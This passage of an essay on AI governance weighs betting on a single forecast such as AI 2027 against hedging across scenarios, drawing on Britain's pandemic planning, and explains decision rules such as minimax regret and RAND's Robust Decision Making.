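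Such stories also tend to run too fast. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a personal essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, attributes this to the planning fallacy. It notes that *AI 2027* always moves to the most plausible next step, whereas real projects meet wars, scandals and new laws. Surprises can also speed things up, but not by as much as firm regulation or the collapse of civilisation could slow them down. A reader of Ord's essay gave the example of a project he might expect to take six months, even though the steps he can list would add up to only four.

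Neither point rules out betting on a scenario, because few plans require all of it to come true. Suppose a law on monitoring AI companies is useful as long as the first two of the six steps happen. The chance of that is 64 percent, and the law would still be useful if China stole nothing. A plan is harder to justify the more of the scenario's details it relies on.

#### The influenza plan

Britain's pandemic preparations show the risk of relying on one scenario. Influenza topped the country's risk register from 2008 to 2020. Hallett (2024), chair of the official COVID-19 inquiry, concluded in *The resilience and preparedness of the United Kingdom* that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic.

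UK officials had planned for two kinds of outbreak. In their 2019 risk assessment, they estimated that an influenza pandemic could kill up to 820,000 people, while any other new disease would kill about 200. They based the second figure on the 2002–2003 outbreak of SARS, a coronavirus that never spread widely. By June 2023, COVID-19 had killed more than 225,000 people in the UK, according to official figures. That was about a quarter of the estimate for influenza and more than a thousand times the estimate for any other new disease.

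Experts across the Western world had called influenza the greatest large-scale threat to health, and Hallett agrees that it was and still is. She therefore thinks it was rational to put influenza first. The mistake was to assume that an influenza scenario could stand in for every pandemic. A coronavirus pandemic was foreseeable after SARS and MERS, a related disease identified in 2012. The government's advisers had also warned that they couldn't estimate how likely or damaging a new disease would be.

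Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's emergency planning secretariat from 2016 to 2020, told the inquiry that nobody can plan for everything and that her staff didn't have the capacity to work through several pandemic scenarios. She has a point about staff time, but officials could have covered the largest gap with one more scenario, a coronavirus that spread as widely as influenza.

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) applies the precedent to AI and attributes the failure to the spread of COVID-19 by people without symptoms, which the planners had not anticipated. This can't be the whole explanation, because Hallett's history of past pandemics shows that symptomless infection was widespread in influenza too. She puts more weight on an assumption in the influenza scenario that many people would inevitably fall ill. Because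 planners expected to treat the sick rather than stop the disease from spreading, they didn't build a testing and contact tracing system that could grow quickly. A plan can therefore fail because of an assumption that planners never questioned, even if they have chosen the right threat.

Britain at least had a record of five influenza pandemics between 1918 and 2009 to work from. Nobody has a comparable record for transformative AI, so the case for relying on one scenario is weaker. Mengesha and colleagues argue that even the most likely AI scenario probably won't happen as predicted. They want governments to build abilities that many emergencies require, such as knowing who has the legal power to shut down an AI that has copied itself onto rented computers.

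#### Missed dates

People can lose credibility if what they predicted doesn't happen by the date they gave. Ord observes that most listeners treat a named year as the moment they can start complaining that nothing has happened. He expects some of this in 2027, because so many people heard about the AI 2027 scenario as a precise prediction. Marcus writes in *The “AI 2027” Scenario* that even Vice President JD Vance says he has read the scenario.

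Lifland defends the choice of 2027 because he thinks authors can set a story in their most likely year if it isn't at the extreme of their distribution and they are open about it. A reader answered that the public would still call the authors "tech-bro idiots" if the year passed uneventfully. A later date would have been safer for the authors but a weaker warning to anyone who needed to prepare for an early arrival. After METR's November report, the team's original date looks less likely to embarrass them than it did a year ago.

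Careful wording can reduce this drawback. In the discussion of the Forethought essay, Ord suggested telling people that leading forecasters can't rule out transformative AI before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. This wording is still vague, but people who use it won't look foolish if transformative AI hasn't arrived by 1 January 2028.

#### Bets that create the danger

Most bets on a scenario don't affect whether it happens. A student who leaves university because she expects AGI soon doesn't bring it closer. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, argues in *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* that a government's bet on winning a race does affect whether the scenario happens.

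He starts by arguing that no government can be confident that spending more on AI will give it military superiority. Experts disagree about what present AI can do, new methods can remove an expected shortage of computing power, and neither side in the race knows how much the other has stolen. A Chinese hacking operation called Volt Typhoon was inside critical American infrastructure for years before anyone discovered it in 2023. Weapons also perform unpredictably in their first real war.

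If one side did appear to be winning, the danger would increase. A government that believed it was losing, rightly or wrongly, might see defeat as a threat to its existence and take extreme measures. Drexler gives the example of a nuclear explosion high above the sea. The electromagnetic pulse would destroy unprotected electronics, including data centres, for hundreds of kilometres without directly killing anyone, and the attacker might gamble that its enemy would retaliate only with a similar strike. So a government that races because it fears a hostile rival could provoke the attack it fears.

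Drexler doesn't ask either side to give up competing at once, so a government could take his first steps even if it expects its rival to race whatever it does. He proposes starting with joint work on verification, safety standards and defensive technology, with a larger shift towards cooperation later. This also relies on a forecast, since he expects advanced AI to make verification much easier and then to let countries produce defensive weapons in huge numbers. But if he is wrong, the main loss from his first steps would be some wasted research.

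After criticising the *AI 2027* model, Titotal similarly advised looking for plans that are "robust to extreme uncertainty" and avoiding actions that could backfire badly.

### The case for betting

Michelle Ma, who works on AI governance, praised titotal's critique of the model but disagreed with this advice. She thinks it is aimed at the few people who may be overreacting, when most people are hardly reacting. Someone who stays in the same job and changes no plans is also betting on a forecast, usually one they haven't examined.

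Ma looked for people who had made life decisions because of short timelines, and the choices she found, such as saving less for a few years and putting off having children, seemed to her like reasonable hedges. She would also defend a talented student who drops out to work at an AI safety nonprofit, because the student will be fine if AI takes decades. Acting too early can be embarrassing and even damage a career, but acting too late could leave people unprotected from mass unemployment or engineered weapons.

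This asymmetry is a good argument for precautions that take little effort. It can't justify every precaution, because anyone can make a scenario sound bad enough to seem worth preparing for. It still matters how likely the scenario is and how much harm a false alarm would do. A false alarm does more harm when a government acts on it than when a student does. Ma herself says there may be a strong case that overreacting does more harm than underreacting in AI governance.

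#### When there is no good middle

Ma also doubts that robust plans exist for much of AI governance, or that they would be any good if they did. The laws that are politically possible within five years differ greatly from those possible within fifty. Someone who expects AGI in a few years might ally with the current administration as soon as possible, while someone who expects it in 30 years might spend a decade building expertise inside a federal agency. Someone who tries to do some of each could do both badly.

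An invented example shows when she is right. The scores are the amount of good each plan does.

| | AI arrives early | AI arrives late |
|---|---|---|
| Plan for early arrival | 10 | 1 |
| Plan for late arrival | 1 | 10 |
| Compromise | 4 | 4 |

If early and late arrival are equally likely, each specialised plan is worth 5.5 and the compromise is worth 4. Moving away from even odds always makes one of the specialised plans worth more than 5.5, so the compromise is never the best choice. Rough evidence can then be enough to decide between the specialised plans. A forecast that raises the chance of early arrival from 50 to 60 percent makes the early plan worth 6.4 and the late one 4.6.

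A better compromise that scored 7 in both cases would reverse this, because it would be the best choice whenever the chance of early arrival was between a third and two-thirds. Ma and titotal therefore disagree partly about how good the available compromises are, which probably varies between kinds of work.

Research may be easier to hedge than politics, because a half-finished political career is no use to an AI. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that an unfinished research programme is still useful if AI arrives early, because people can give it to AI systems to continue. Without it, they would have to rely more on the AI's own judgment about what to study. If handing over the work raised the late plan's score under early arrival from 1 to 5, the early plan would be better only when the chance of early arrival was above 64 percent, instead of 50. The benefit depends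 on people being able to trust the AI systems with the work.

#### Extra weight for early scenarios

Some people give early scenarios more weight than their probability alone would justify, and Greenblatt defended this in a reply to Ord. Few people are working on AI risk now, so each of them makes more difference. They can also aim their work more precisely, because an early transformation would happen in a world much like today's. He thinks an early arrival would be more dangerous, which leaves more risk to reduce. He also thinks work aimed at an early arrival usually stays useful if AI comes later, while work aimed at later dates tends to be less useful if AI comes early. In the spring of 2026 he put the chance that AI would fully automate AI research at about 25 percent within two and a half years and 50 percent within five.

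Forethought's note on short timelines lists reasons to give later dates more weight. The effective altruism community, which funds and staffs much of this work, has grown by 10 to 25 percent a year. At that rate, in eight years it would be two to six times its present size, and it would understand the problem better. Some projects also need years to have an effect. Student outreach does little good if transformative AI arrives before the students graduate, and a politician who wins a state office needs years to reach a more powerful one.

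The note's case for concentrating on the next ten years applies only to preventing an AI takeover. Other work, such as preventing a small group from using AI to seize power, probably achieves the most in scenarios more than ten years away. The case for giving extra weight to early dates is therefore strongest for people who mainly fear a takeover and can start work immediately.

### Ord's broad timelines

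Ord thinks most people shouldn't choose between short and long timelines. Well-informed experts have disagreed for years, and he argues that anyone who adopts a narrow range must assume they see more clearly than many of these experts. Many of the experts have broad distributions themselves. Even Kokotajlo does, though he is known for short timelines.

Ord's own distribution is broader. Writing in early 2026, he gave a median of 2038 for transformative AI and an 80 percent range of three to a hundred years away. Even a range this wide rules out some common plans. A minister who accepts it can't ignore the possibility that AI will transform the world before the next election, or reject a training scheme because it takes eight years to produce results.

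Ord distinguishes hedging from betting. Hedging means putting somewhat more effort into preparing for early AI than its probability alone would justify, because the world will be least ready for it. He wants governments, universities and civil society to hedge much more. He believes people who already work on AI risk are hedging strongly, and worries they may have gone further and begun to bet on early AI.

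We can illustrate the difference with a calculation that uses Kokotajlo's distribution, again divided by presidential term. We assume that effort aimed at the current term does twice as much good as the same effort aimed at any later period.

| When AI arrives | Probability | Value of effort | Probability × value | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current term | 28% | 2 | 56 | 44% |
| Next term | 35% | 1 | 35 | 27% |
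| The term after that | 13% | 1 | 13 | 10% |
| Later | 24% | 1 | 24 | 19% |

Doubling the value of early effort raises the current term's share from 28 to about 44 percent, which is still less than half. The share would reach half only if early effort were worth about 2.6 times as much. Ord gives transformative AI a one in five chance of arriving within five years, so on his estimate early effort would have to be worth four times as much.

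Newer forecasts change this result. *AI 2027* now forecasts a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, well before the presidential term ends in January 2029. Ord used a slightly different milestone, but suppose someone gave the first period a 60 percent chance. With the same multiplier of two, its share would be 75 percent. This person should put most of their effort into early scenarios, but the remaining quarter is still too much to ignore.

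Preparing for a late arrival also means preparing for a world different from today's, so Ord would put less effort into approaches that depend on current companies and politicians. He would also be less willing to compromise his values to please those now in charge, and would spend less time following daily news about which company is ahead. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains their best about half the time after they allow for AI timelines. People's best option is often several times better than their second best, so it can lose some of its value and still be the best.

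### One person and a whole field

A share of 44 percent for early scenarios is a rough guide to dividing effort across a whole field, where the hundredth person to work on a problem usually adds less than the tenth. Each person doesn't have to split their week in the same proportion, and can specialise and leave the rest to others.

Suppose a field of 100 researchers should ideally have 44 working on the current term and 56 on later periods, but actually has 60 on the current term and 40 on later periods. Under a simple model, a newcomer's contribution is proportional to her group's ideal size divided by its actual size, which is 56/40 = 1.4 for later periods and 44/60 = 0.73 for the current term. She would therefore do almost twice as much good by preparing for late arrival, even if she expects AI to come early.

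Nobody has measured how the field divides its effort, and people in it disagree about what counts as preparing for early AI. One reader told Ord that the field isn't hedging well because it does a lot of alignment research and much less to buy time, even though alignment is least likely to succeed if AI comes soon. The reader added that research on other problems almost never explains how anyone would solve them on a short timeline.

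Specialisation can also make a field more robust. In the example with three plans, suppose half the organisations prepare for early arrival and half for late. Their average score is (10 + 1)/2 = 5.5 whether AI arrives early or late, compared with 4 if they all compromise. However, half of them will have prepared for the wrong scenario.

Anton Leicht, in *Powerless Predictions*, recommends this approach to AI policy organisations. He argues that they usually win only in the few weeks after a shock, such as the first major case of misuse or a wave of layoffs, and that this is too little time to build credibility. So an organisation that expects job losses to come first should ally with trade unions now, hire people who know labour policy, and accept that it may become nearly obsolete if something else happens. If every organisation hedges, he warns, none will be ready to lead when an opportunity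 comes, and unions or the national security establishment will take over the debate.

One weakness of this advice is that organisations would be betting on which issue becomes politically important first, and forecasters have been worse at predicting politics than technology. Leicht replies that organisations need only see further ahead than their competitors, which is a lower standard. Another weakness is that the field stays robust only if its organisations make different bets. Leicht trusts funders and public attention to keep the bets varied, but groups that share funders and read the same forecasts may all bet on the same scenario. Even a long list of scenarios can focus mostly on one kind of event. Mengesha and colleagues point out that 12 of the American government's 15 national planning scenarios for emergencies were about terrorism.

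### When a bet is defensible

Someone who is considering a bet can ask five questions.

- **Can they recover if the scenario doesn't happen?** MIRI's essay recommends "Kelly bets", after a formula for how much of their money gamblers should stake. Someone with a 60 percent chance of winning an even-money bet should risk only 20 percent of it, because a person who stakes everything each time will eventually go broke.
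- **How much of the story does the plan need?** A plan that needs AI to automate AI research is safer than one that also needs a particular company to do it in a particular year.
- **Does the bet beat the best hedge?** If a bet would do 10 points better than the hedge when the scenario happens and 3 points worse when it doesn't, it is worth making once the scenario's probability passes 3/13, or about 23 percent. A bet can therefore make sense on something that probably won't happen.
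- **Is anyone else preparing for the other scenarios?**
- **Could the bet make the danger more likely?**

Ma's student passes fairly easily. She can go back to university, her work depends only on AI arriving early, and plenty of other people are still taking degrees. An organisation that specialises in job losses can also pass, if its staff could find other work and other groups cover other threats.

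A national government will find it harder to bet on one scenario. Britain's influenza plan left out a contact tracing system, and nobody else was going to build one, so the country had none. A government that stakes its security on winning an AI race may also be unable to recover from losing, and according to Drexler's argument, appearing to win could make an attack more likely.

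## How to test interventions across many scenarios

A government that can't safely plan for only one scenario can describe many possible futures, judge how well each option would do in each one, and choose by a rule it has stated in advance. Planners of water supplies and electricity networks already work this way. They don't have to agree on which future is likely, but their choice of scenarios can predetermine which option scores best.

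### Building the scenarios

Planners start by listing the features of the world that could change which option is best. Convergence Analysis, a research organisation that recommends scenario planning for AI governance, gives the examples of when transformative AI arrives and how hard it is to make AI safe. Planners can leave out any feature that adds the same amount to every option's value, since it can't change the choice. The list also depends on who is planning, because a small charity has to treat international safety standards as outside its control, while a government might help to write them.

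A planner who varies only one feature gets a few scenarios. The economist Anton Korinek used three: business as usual, AGI in about 20 years and AGI in about five. Anthropic used three levels of difficulty for making AI safe, which it called optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic. Combining Korinek's three with Anthropic's three gives nine scenarios.

The combinations matter because the effect of one feature can depend on another. Someone who considers the two features separately will probably want safety to be easy and AGI to take 20 years rather than five. But if safety is easy, they may want AGI sooner, because its benefits would come sooner.

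The number of combinations grows quickly as features are added. Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield studied whether the European Union could still enforce its competition law as AI develops. They varied four features with three values each: the main input behind AI progress, the speed of progress, the capability of the systems and the number of leading developers. A fifth feature, who the developers are and whether they compete or cooperate, had six values. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 6 = 486 combinations, too many to work through by hand, so they mostly examined one feature at a time, which doesn't show how features interact.

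*Examining the Differential Risk from High-level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) used 14 features with 47 possible values in total, which gives 15,116,544 combinations. Spending one minute on each, without stopping, would take almost 29 years. Convergence Analysis puts the limit for working through combinations by hand at about four to six features.

### Reducing the number

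One way to reduce the number is to find values that tend to go together. Kilian and colleagues asked experts to forecast each feature, then used a computer method called general morphological analysis to find clusters in the answers. This gave them four scenarios, and they wrote a short story for each. A planner can easily test a policy against four scenarios, but these four describe what experts expected, and experts have often been wrong about AI. A future that hardly any of them expected is unlikely to form a cluster.

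Another approach is to draw a causal map. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, by Sam Clarke and other researchers, maps 26 factors that affect the chance of an existential catastrophe, either directly or through one another. A planner can change one factor, such as how much companies spend on safety, and follow its effects through the map instead of listing every combination of factors. But a missing or mistaken link can lead to the wrong policy, and someone has to do most of the work before the map is useful. Convergence Analysis adds that safety engineers have moved away from simple cause-and-effect diagrams for complex systems.

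Planners can also choose scenarios for their variety. Mengesha and colleagues ask three either-or questions about each type of threat and find one scenario for each of the eight combinations of answers. For loss of control over AI, they ask whether access to the AI is concentrated or widespread, whether the harm is tangible, and whether AI has already begun to improve itself. If several scenarios fit the same answers, they keep the more severe one. This method makes planners consider combinations they might have overlooked, but it gives unlikely combinations as many scenarios as likely ones.

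The American national planning scenarios show what can happen when planners don't control for variety. Because 12 of the 15 were about terrorism, the list of emergency capabilities officials drew from them also leaned towards terrorism. Suppose officials had ranked equipment by the number of scenarios in which it would help. Equipment useful only against terrorists would have scored 12, and equipment useful only in the other emergencies would have scored 3. Assuming that terrorism was four times as likely as everything else combined would have produced the same ranking, even if none of the officials believed that. The scenarios also dated from the mid-2000s and kept shaping the list long after the threats had changed.

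Sarma and colleagues recommend that planners focus on scenarios that are plausible, serious and lacking adequate preparation. This is a sensible way to find gaps, but because the scenarios are selected partly for lack of preparation, planners shouldn't treat the share in which a policy succeeds as its chance of success.

### Scoring the options

Before scoring interventions, planners have to decide what counts as success. They can score an intervention by how much it reduces the chance of a catastrophe, or by how much it helps bring about a particular good outcome, which Convergence Analysis calls a "theory of victory". The organisation thinks the second measure may be more useful, since it is easier to design a plan to reach one outcome than a plan to avoid many.

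The scores also need to cover a long enough period. A plan that holds the risk of an existential catastrophe at 1 percent a year still leaves a risk of about 63 percent over a century. And a plan that minimises the risk from AI isn't always the best overall, because AI might help people prevent other catastrophes.

Suppose the foundation from the opening section, which was choosing between emergency preparation and institution-building, finds a third programme. Option C trains independent testers, who could start work soon and would still be useful to a regulator years later. It scores 7 if timelines are short and 6 if they are long. These scores are also invented.

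| | Short timelines | Long timelines | Regret if short | Regret if long | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A: emergency preparation | 10 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Option B: institution-building | 2 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Option C: independent testers | 7 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

Option C isn't the best choice in either scenario. Whether the foundation should choose it depends on the decision rule.

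#### Expected value

If p is the chance that timelines are short, the expected value of option C is 7p + 6(1 − p) = 6 + p. The expected values of A and B are still 3 + 7p and 8 − 6p. C beats B when p is above 2/7, or about 29 percent, and beats A when p is below 50 percent. The foundation should therefore choose institution-building below 29 percent, independent testers between 29 and 50 percent, and emergency preparation above 50 percent.

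Expected value makes full use of whatever the foundation knows about probabilities. It is less helpful to a group whose members can't agree on whether those probabilities are above or below 29 or 50 percent.

#### Minimax regret

Regret is how much worse an option does in a scenario than the best option for that scenario. If timelines are long, emergency preparation scores 3 and institution-building scores 8, so the regret of choosing emergency preparation is 5. Under *minimax regret*, a rule that the statistician L. J. Savage described in the early 1950s, planners find each option's largest regret and choose the option whose largest regret is smallest.

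Here they would choose option C, because it never falls more than 3 points short of the best available choice. They don't need a probability to work this out. But if the foundation has good reason to think that the chance of short timelines is 80 percent, choosing C gives up 1.8 points of expected value, because A is then worth 8.6 and C is worth 6.8.

Planners could instead compare the worst score of each option, but then a single scenario in which every option does badly can determine the choice. Suppose the foundation adds a third scenario in which AI arrives so suddenly that A and C achieve nothing and B scores 1. B now has the best worst score, so the foundation would choose it for a one-point advantage in that scenario, even though B scores 5 points less than C if timelines are short. The foundation would still choose C under minimax regret, because C's largest regret is still 3.

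Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, compared these two rules on random problems with three options and two equally likely scenarios, where each cost was a random number between 0 and 1. The average cost was 0.343 when choosing the option with the lowest worst-case cost and 0.329 when using minimax regret. The improvement is small, but it required no probabilities.

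#### Good enough in most scenarios

Planners can also set a minimum score and count the scenarios in which each option reaches it. The economist Herbert Simon called this kind of choice "satisficing". If the foundation needs a score of at least 6, C passes in both scenarios and each of the others passes in only one. If it needs only 3, A also passes in both and ties with C.

This rule is easy to explain and works with rough scores, which suits AI policy. But it treats a narrow failure the same as a disaster. An option that does well in 19 scenarios and causes a catastrophe in the twentieth has a 95 percent success rate. Planners who use the rule should also set a limit on how much harm they will accept in any scenario.

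### Robust Decision Making

Thousands of scenarios are too many to score by hand, so *Robust Decision Making* (RDM), the RAND method outlined in the opening section, uses computers to find where a plan fails. Planners can then revise the plan. Lempert explains in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (2019) that the method combines scenarios with decision analysis and computer modelling.

The people involved first agree on what they can do, what they can't control and how they will measure success. Analysts then write a computer model that connects all three. They run it hundreds or thousands of times to work out what would follow from each set of assumptions, rather than to forecast what will happen.

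Lempert and colleagues give the example of the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which supplies water in Southern California. The agency hadn't considered climate change in its 2005 plan. RAND tested the plan in 200 cases with different assumptions about six uncertain factors, and counted the plan as failing in a case if the total cost was at least 20 percent higher than the agency had expected. The plan failed in about 120 cases.

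The analysts then looked for what the failures had in common. The plan became expensive only when three things happened together: rainfall dropped by at least 10 percent, the amount of water soaking into the ground dropped by at least 3 percent, and climate change affected imported water more than expected. This let the agency's managers discuss one specific danger instead of 200 cases.

They also tested changes to the plan. If the agency kept the same first steps but compared supply with demand every five years and acted when the gap grew too large, failures fell from about 120 to about 30. The agency chose this version and added more water recycling and storage, which reduced failures to 25. The new plan won support even from customers who doubted climate change, because they could see where the old plan was weak without accepting a climate forecast.

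A search like this can also show which assumption an argument depends on. In 2007 the US Congress was deciding whether to renew a law under which the government shares insurers' losses from large terrorist attacks. The Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office had concluded that the law would cost taxpayers money. RAND varied 17 uncertain factors and found that the two most important were the chance of a very large attack and how much Congress would pay uninsured owners afterwards. The two agencies had assumed that Congress would pay these owners nothing. With almost any other assumption, the law saved taxpayers money, and Congress renewed it.

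#### How likely would the failures have to be?

Few plans succeed in every future, so planners also need to decide which failures to accept. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) shows how to do this with a simple model of economic growth and pollution in the twenty-first century.

One of their strategies set fixed limits on how fast pollution could grow. It seemed to work well until they had a computer search for futures in which its regret was high. They found that if cutting pollution in poor countries cost about ten times as much as it had in the past, the limits could wreck those countries' economies. They therefore designed a strategy called Safety Valve, which relaxes the limits whenever they would cost more than 1 percent of a region's income.

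They tested Safety Valve in 2,278 futures, and it had high regret in 51 of them. They then found the strategy that did best on average in those 51 futures. Each of the 51 would have to be nearly ten times as likely as each of the other futures before people should switch to that strategy.

If all the futures are equally likely, the 51 failures have a combined probability of about 2 percent. If each failure is ten times as likely as each of the other futures, the combined probability is (51 × 10)/(2,227 + 51 × 10), or about 19 percent. People who estimate this probability at 1 percent and people who estimate it at 15 percent can therefore both support Safety Valve. This is the same kind of break-even point as the foundation's, but here the analysts used the search to find out which probability matters.

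#### Using RDM for AI

In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that AI companies' safety policies need to be tested across many scenarios. The policies mostly treat each danger separately and cover what one company will do. For example, they lack a response to a cyberattack that disables a biology laboratory's safety systems, or to a model that escapes its developer's control but fails to improve itself. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which companies, cloud providers and government agencies would file their responses to a shared set of scenarios. A regulator could then spot gaps and incompatible plans before a crisis.

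Testing AI policy by computer is harder than testing a water plan. Engineers know a good deal about how rainfall affects a reservoir, but nobody has a similarly reliable model of how a law would affect an AI company, its rivals and foreign governments. Thousands of runs would mostly show the consequences of the modeller's guesses. Lempert and colleagues say that even the model in their own study was too simple to guide actual policy. For now, planners testing AI policies have to rely more on people's judgment of each scenario.

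### A pilot on government readiness

Mengesha and colleagues tried testing interventions across many scenarios in August 2026. They wanted to know which abilities governments should build to handle AI crises, without first deciding which crisis was most likely.

The researchers covered four classes of threat: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, and biological and cyber threats involving AI. Eight scenarios in each class make 32, although the paper gives totals of 28 and 29 elsewhere. They also listed 65 government capabilities, each pairing an action with a target, such as cutting off access to an AI model already in use.

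For each capability and scenario, they asked three yes-or-no questions, which they call gates:

- Does the scenario create a need for this capability?
- Could a competent government use it in time without special preparation?
- Would the response fail without it?

If the scenario created no need for the capability, they left the other ratings blank. Otherwise they rated its effectiveness and its harm to others on three-point scales. They used coarse scales because a few raters can rank capabilities roughly more reliably than they can score them precisely. They wrote down their reasons before choosing a score.

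The researchers then compared five decision rules. Under each one, they ranked every capability by the share of scenarios in which it met the rule's conditions.

| Rule | What the capability must do in a scenario |
|---|---|
| No-regret | Help at least partly, without severe harm to others |
| Decisive-only | Change the course of the crisis, without severe harm to others |
| Do-no-harm | Help at least partly, at a cost only in money and effort |
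| Load-bearing | Help at least partly and have no substitute |
| Worst-case | Meet the load-bearing conditions in a scenario that threatens humanity's existence |

"No-regret" has a looser meaning here than in the foundation's table. A capability can pass even if another one would have done much better.

Institutional mobilisation (getting the relevant public bodies to act) and joint action with other countries ranked at or near the top under most of the rules. The exception was the decisive-only rule, because coordination helped in many crises but rarely ended one. Institutional mobilisation met that rule's conditions in only 4 percent of scenarios, while cutting off AI systems already in use met them in 32 percent, the highest share.

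If this pattern holds up, a government could start improving coordination before it decides how cautious to be. But some agreement between the rankings is inevitable because the five rules aren't independent. Any capability that passes the decisive-only or do-no-harm rule in a scenario also passes the no-regret rule, and any that passes the worst-case rule also passes the load-bearing rule. Broad capabilities also have an advantage, since nearly every crisis requires public bodies to do something.

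The ratings also suggest where governments most need to prepare in advance. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 rated capabilities, with no substitute for any of them, so lacking one could make the whole response fail. The researchers estimated the gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could improvise at 62 percent for loss of control and 57 percent for concentration of power. For biological and cyber threats, where governments already have relevant agencies, the gap was 38 and 36 percent.

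These results are very preliminary. The team rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, and nobody rated any of them more than twice. Some of the other 52 might rank above coordination. The researchers did the rating themselves, and many of their answers are informed guesses because no government has faced these crises. A full version would need thousands of ratings from outside experts. The pilot shows that a small team can carry out the procedure, but a government shouldn't set its budget by the ranking.

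### Objections

#### Leaving out probabilities can hide them

Planners who refuse to assign probabilities still have to choose which scenarios to include. Anderson and Zachary argue that this choice is often as arbitrary as the probabilities it replaces.

Suppose someone adds a scenario to the foundation's example with extremely long timelines, in which institution-building is worth 16, independent testers 5 and emergency preparation 3. The largest regret of choosing the testers rises from 3 to 11, while the largest regret of choosing institution-building is still 8. Under minimax regret, the foundation should switch to institution-building, even if everyone thinks the new scenario has a one-in-a-thousand chance. Savage recognised that his rule can be too sensitive to unlikely scenarios with extreme consequences.

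A long list of scenarios doesn't necessarily help. Anderson and Zachary prove that when planners choose amounts, such as how much to spend on each of two programmes, the minimax answer often depends on very few scenarios. Under fairly general conditions, the answer for two amounts depends on at most three scenarios, even if the planners listed a thousand.

Counting scenarios has a similar problem, as the terrorism example showed. The loss-of-control design of Mengesha and colleagues builds eight scenarios from three either-or questions, one of which is whether AI has begun to improve itself. Half of the scenarios therefore involve self-improving AI, and counting successes across all eight treats it as having an even chance. Mengesha and colleagues accept this point, writing that "library composition becomes the implicit weighting".

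One reply is that planners can use the scenarios to find weaknesses and bring in probabilities later. Lempert and colleagues did this when they worked out how likely Safety Valve's failures would have to be. People can judge a few important probabilities more carefully than dozens of unimportant ones.

They also recommend including some implausible scenarios, because missing an important one would be worse, and then checking any that affect the decision. The check is essential because a planner who includes implausible scenarios and applies minimax regret automatically could end up basing the whole decision on the least plausible one.

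As a compromise, Anderson and Zachary suggest that planners build the set around a few core scenarios and treat each extreme version as less likely than its core scenario. People then need to agree only on which of two scenarios is more likely. This stops an extreme version from counting as much as its core scenario, though it doesn't make the choice of scenarios neutral.

#### The answer can depend on which options are listed

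Suppose the foundation also considers option D, a crash programme that scores 14 if timelines are short and 0 if they are long. The best score for short timelines rises from 10 to 14, so every other option's regret in that scenario rises by 4.

| | Short timelines | Long timelines | Largest regret before D | Largest regret after D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A: emergency preparation | 10 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
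| Option B: institution-building | 2 | 8 | 8 | 12 |
| Option C: independent testers | 7 | 6 | 3 | 7 |
| Option D: crash programme | 14 | 0 | – | 8 |

The foundation should now switch from independent testers to emergency preparation, although it has learned nothing new about either and doesn't choose the crash programme. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) notes that decision theorists have long known about this problem.

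It also lets people rig the result. Anderson and Zachary prove that if an option is best in at least one scenario, someone can make it win under minimax regret by adding another option with suitable scores. This matters when companies propose the options. Britain's electricity system operator has used minimax regret in its yearly decisions about which network projects to start.

One defence is that regret ought to depend on what was possible. If the crash programme would have worked, the foundation loses more by missing it, and a minister would have more to explain afterwards. The effect is also limited, because a new option can change which of the others wins only if it beats all of them in at least one scenario. Planners therefore only need to look closely at options that do this and make sure they are realistic.

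Another remedy is to compare each option's score with the median score in each scenario, because adding one extravagant proposal usually changes the median less than it changes the best score. In the foundation's example, adding option D raises the best score for short timelines by 4 points but the median by only 1.5.

Anderson and Zachary prove that using any regret-based rule that ignores irrelevant options amounts to maximising expected value under some set of probabilities, so such a rule doesn't avoid probabilities. Planners can at least work out which probabilities would justify their choice. With the crash programme on the list, independent testers have the highest expected value when the chance of short timelines is between 29 and 46 percent. Emergency preparation doesn't have the highest expected value at any probability, so the foundation has a strong reason to overrule minimax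 regret here.

#### No method covers scenarios that nobody thought of

Running a model millions of times tests only the factors the model includes. Lempert and colleagues' model of the twenty-first century didn't include education, so it couldn't have shown that building schools was a good policy, however many times they ran it. Similarly, a set of AI scenarios built around three questions leaves out any danger that depends on a fourth question.

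The RAND researchers tried to reduce this problem by asking a panel of colleagues to think of surprises that could defeat Safety Valve. The panel suggested a sudden technological advance, a global epidemic, and future generations who live in a virtual world and stop caring about the environment. The researchers added these to the model. The technological advance made the most difference, but people would still have needed to believe that each future in which Safety Valve failed was about five times as likely as each other future before giving it up. The researchers admit that with more time the panel could probably have found a surprise that defeated it.

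Planners don't need to foresee an event exactly, because a plan that works in a similar scenario may also work in the real one. Many apparent surprises were foreseeable, as Hallett found with the coronavirus pandemic in Britain. If British officials had searched for the conditions under which their plan failed, they would have tested it against a far higher death toll from a new disease than they had assumed.

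Plans that include regular checks also do better when something unexpected happens. The water agency compares supply and demand every five years, so it would notice a shortage even if none of the 200 cases included the cause. Regular checks help only if the problem affects something people measure and leaves them time to respond. They protect less against an AI crisis that develops in days, or against a possibility that would make the intervention itself harmful.

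## Which interventions hold up across scenarios

Four scenarios cover much of the disagreement about timing, takeoff and diffusion.

- In a *hidden takeoff*, AI automates AI research inside one company within a few years, and outsiders see little of it until late.
- In a *visible decade*, capabilities grow quickly for about ten years, and people can watch and respond.
- In a *slow diffusion*, AI becomes very capable, but firms and public bodies take decades to use it widely.
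- In a *long stall*, current methods stop improving, and progress resumes only when researchers find a new approach.

The rapid progress of 2026 makes a long stall look the least likely of these, though one could still begin later.

The table rates nine proposals under the four scenarios. A model's *weights* are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. *Incident reporting* means that companies must tell a public body when their AI does something dangerous. The ratings are judgements, not measurements. An asterisk marks a rating based on judgement alone, while the others also have some support from an event or a published assessment.

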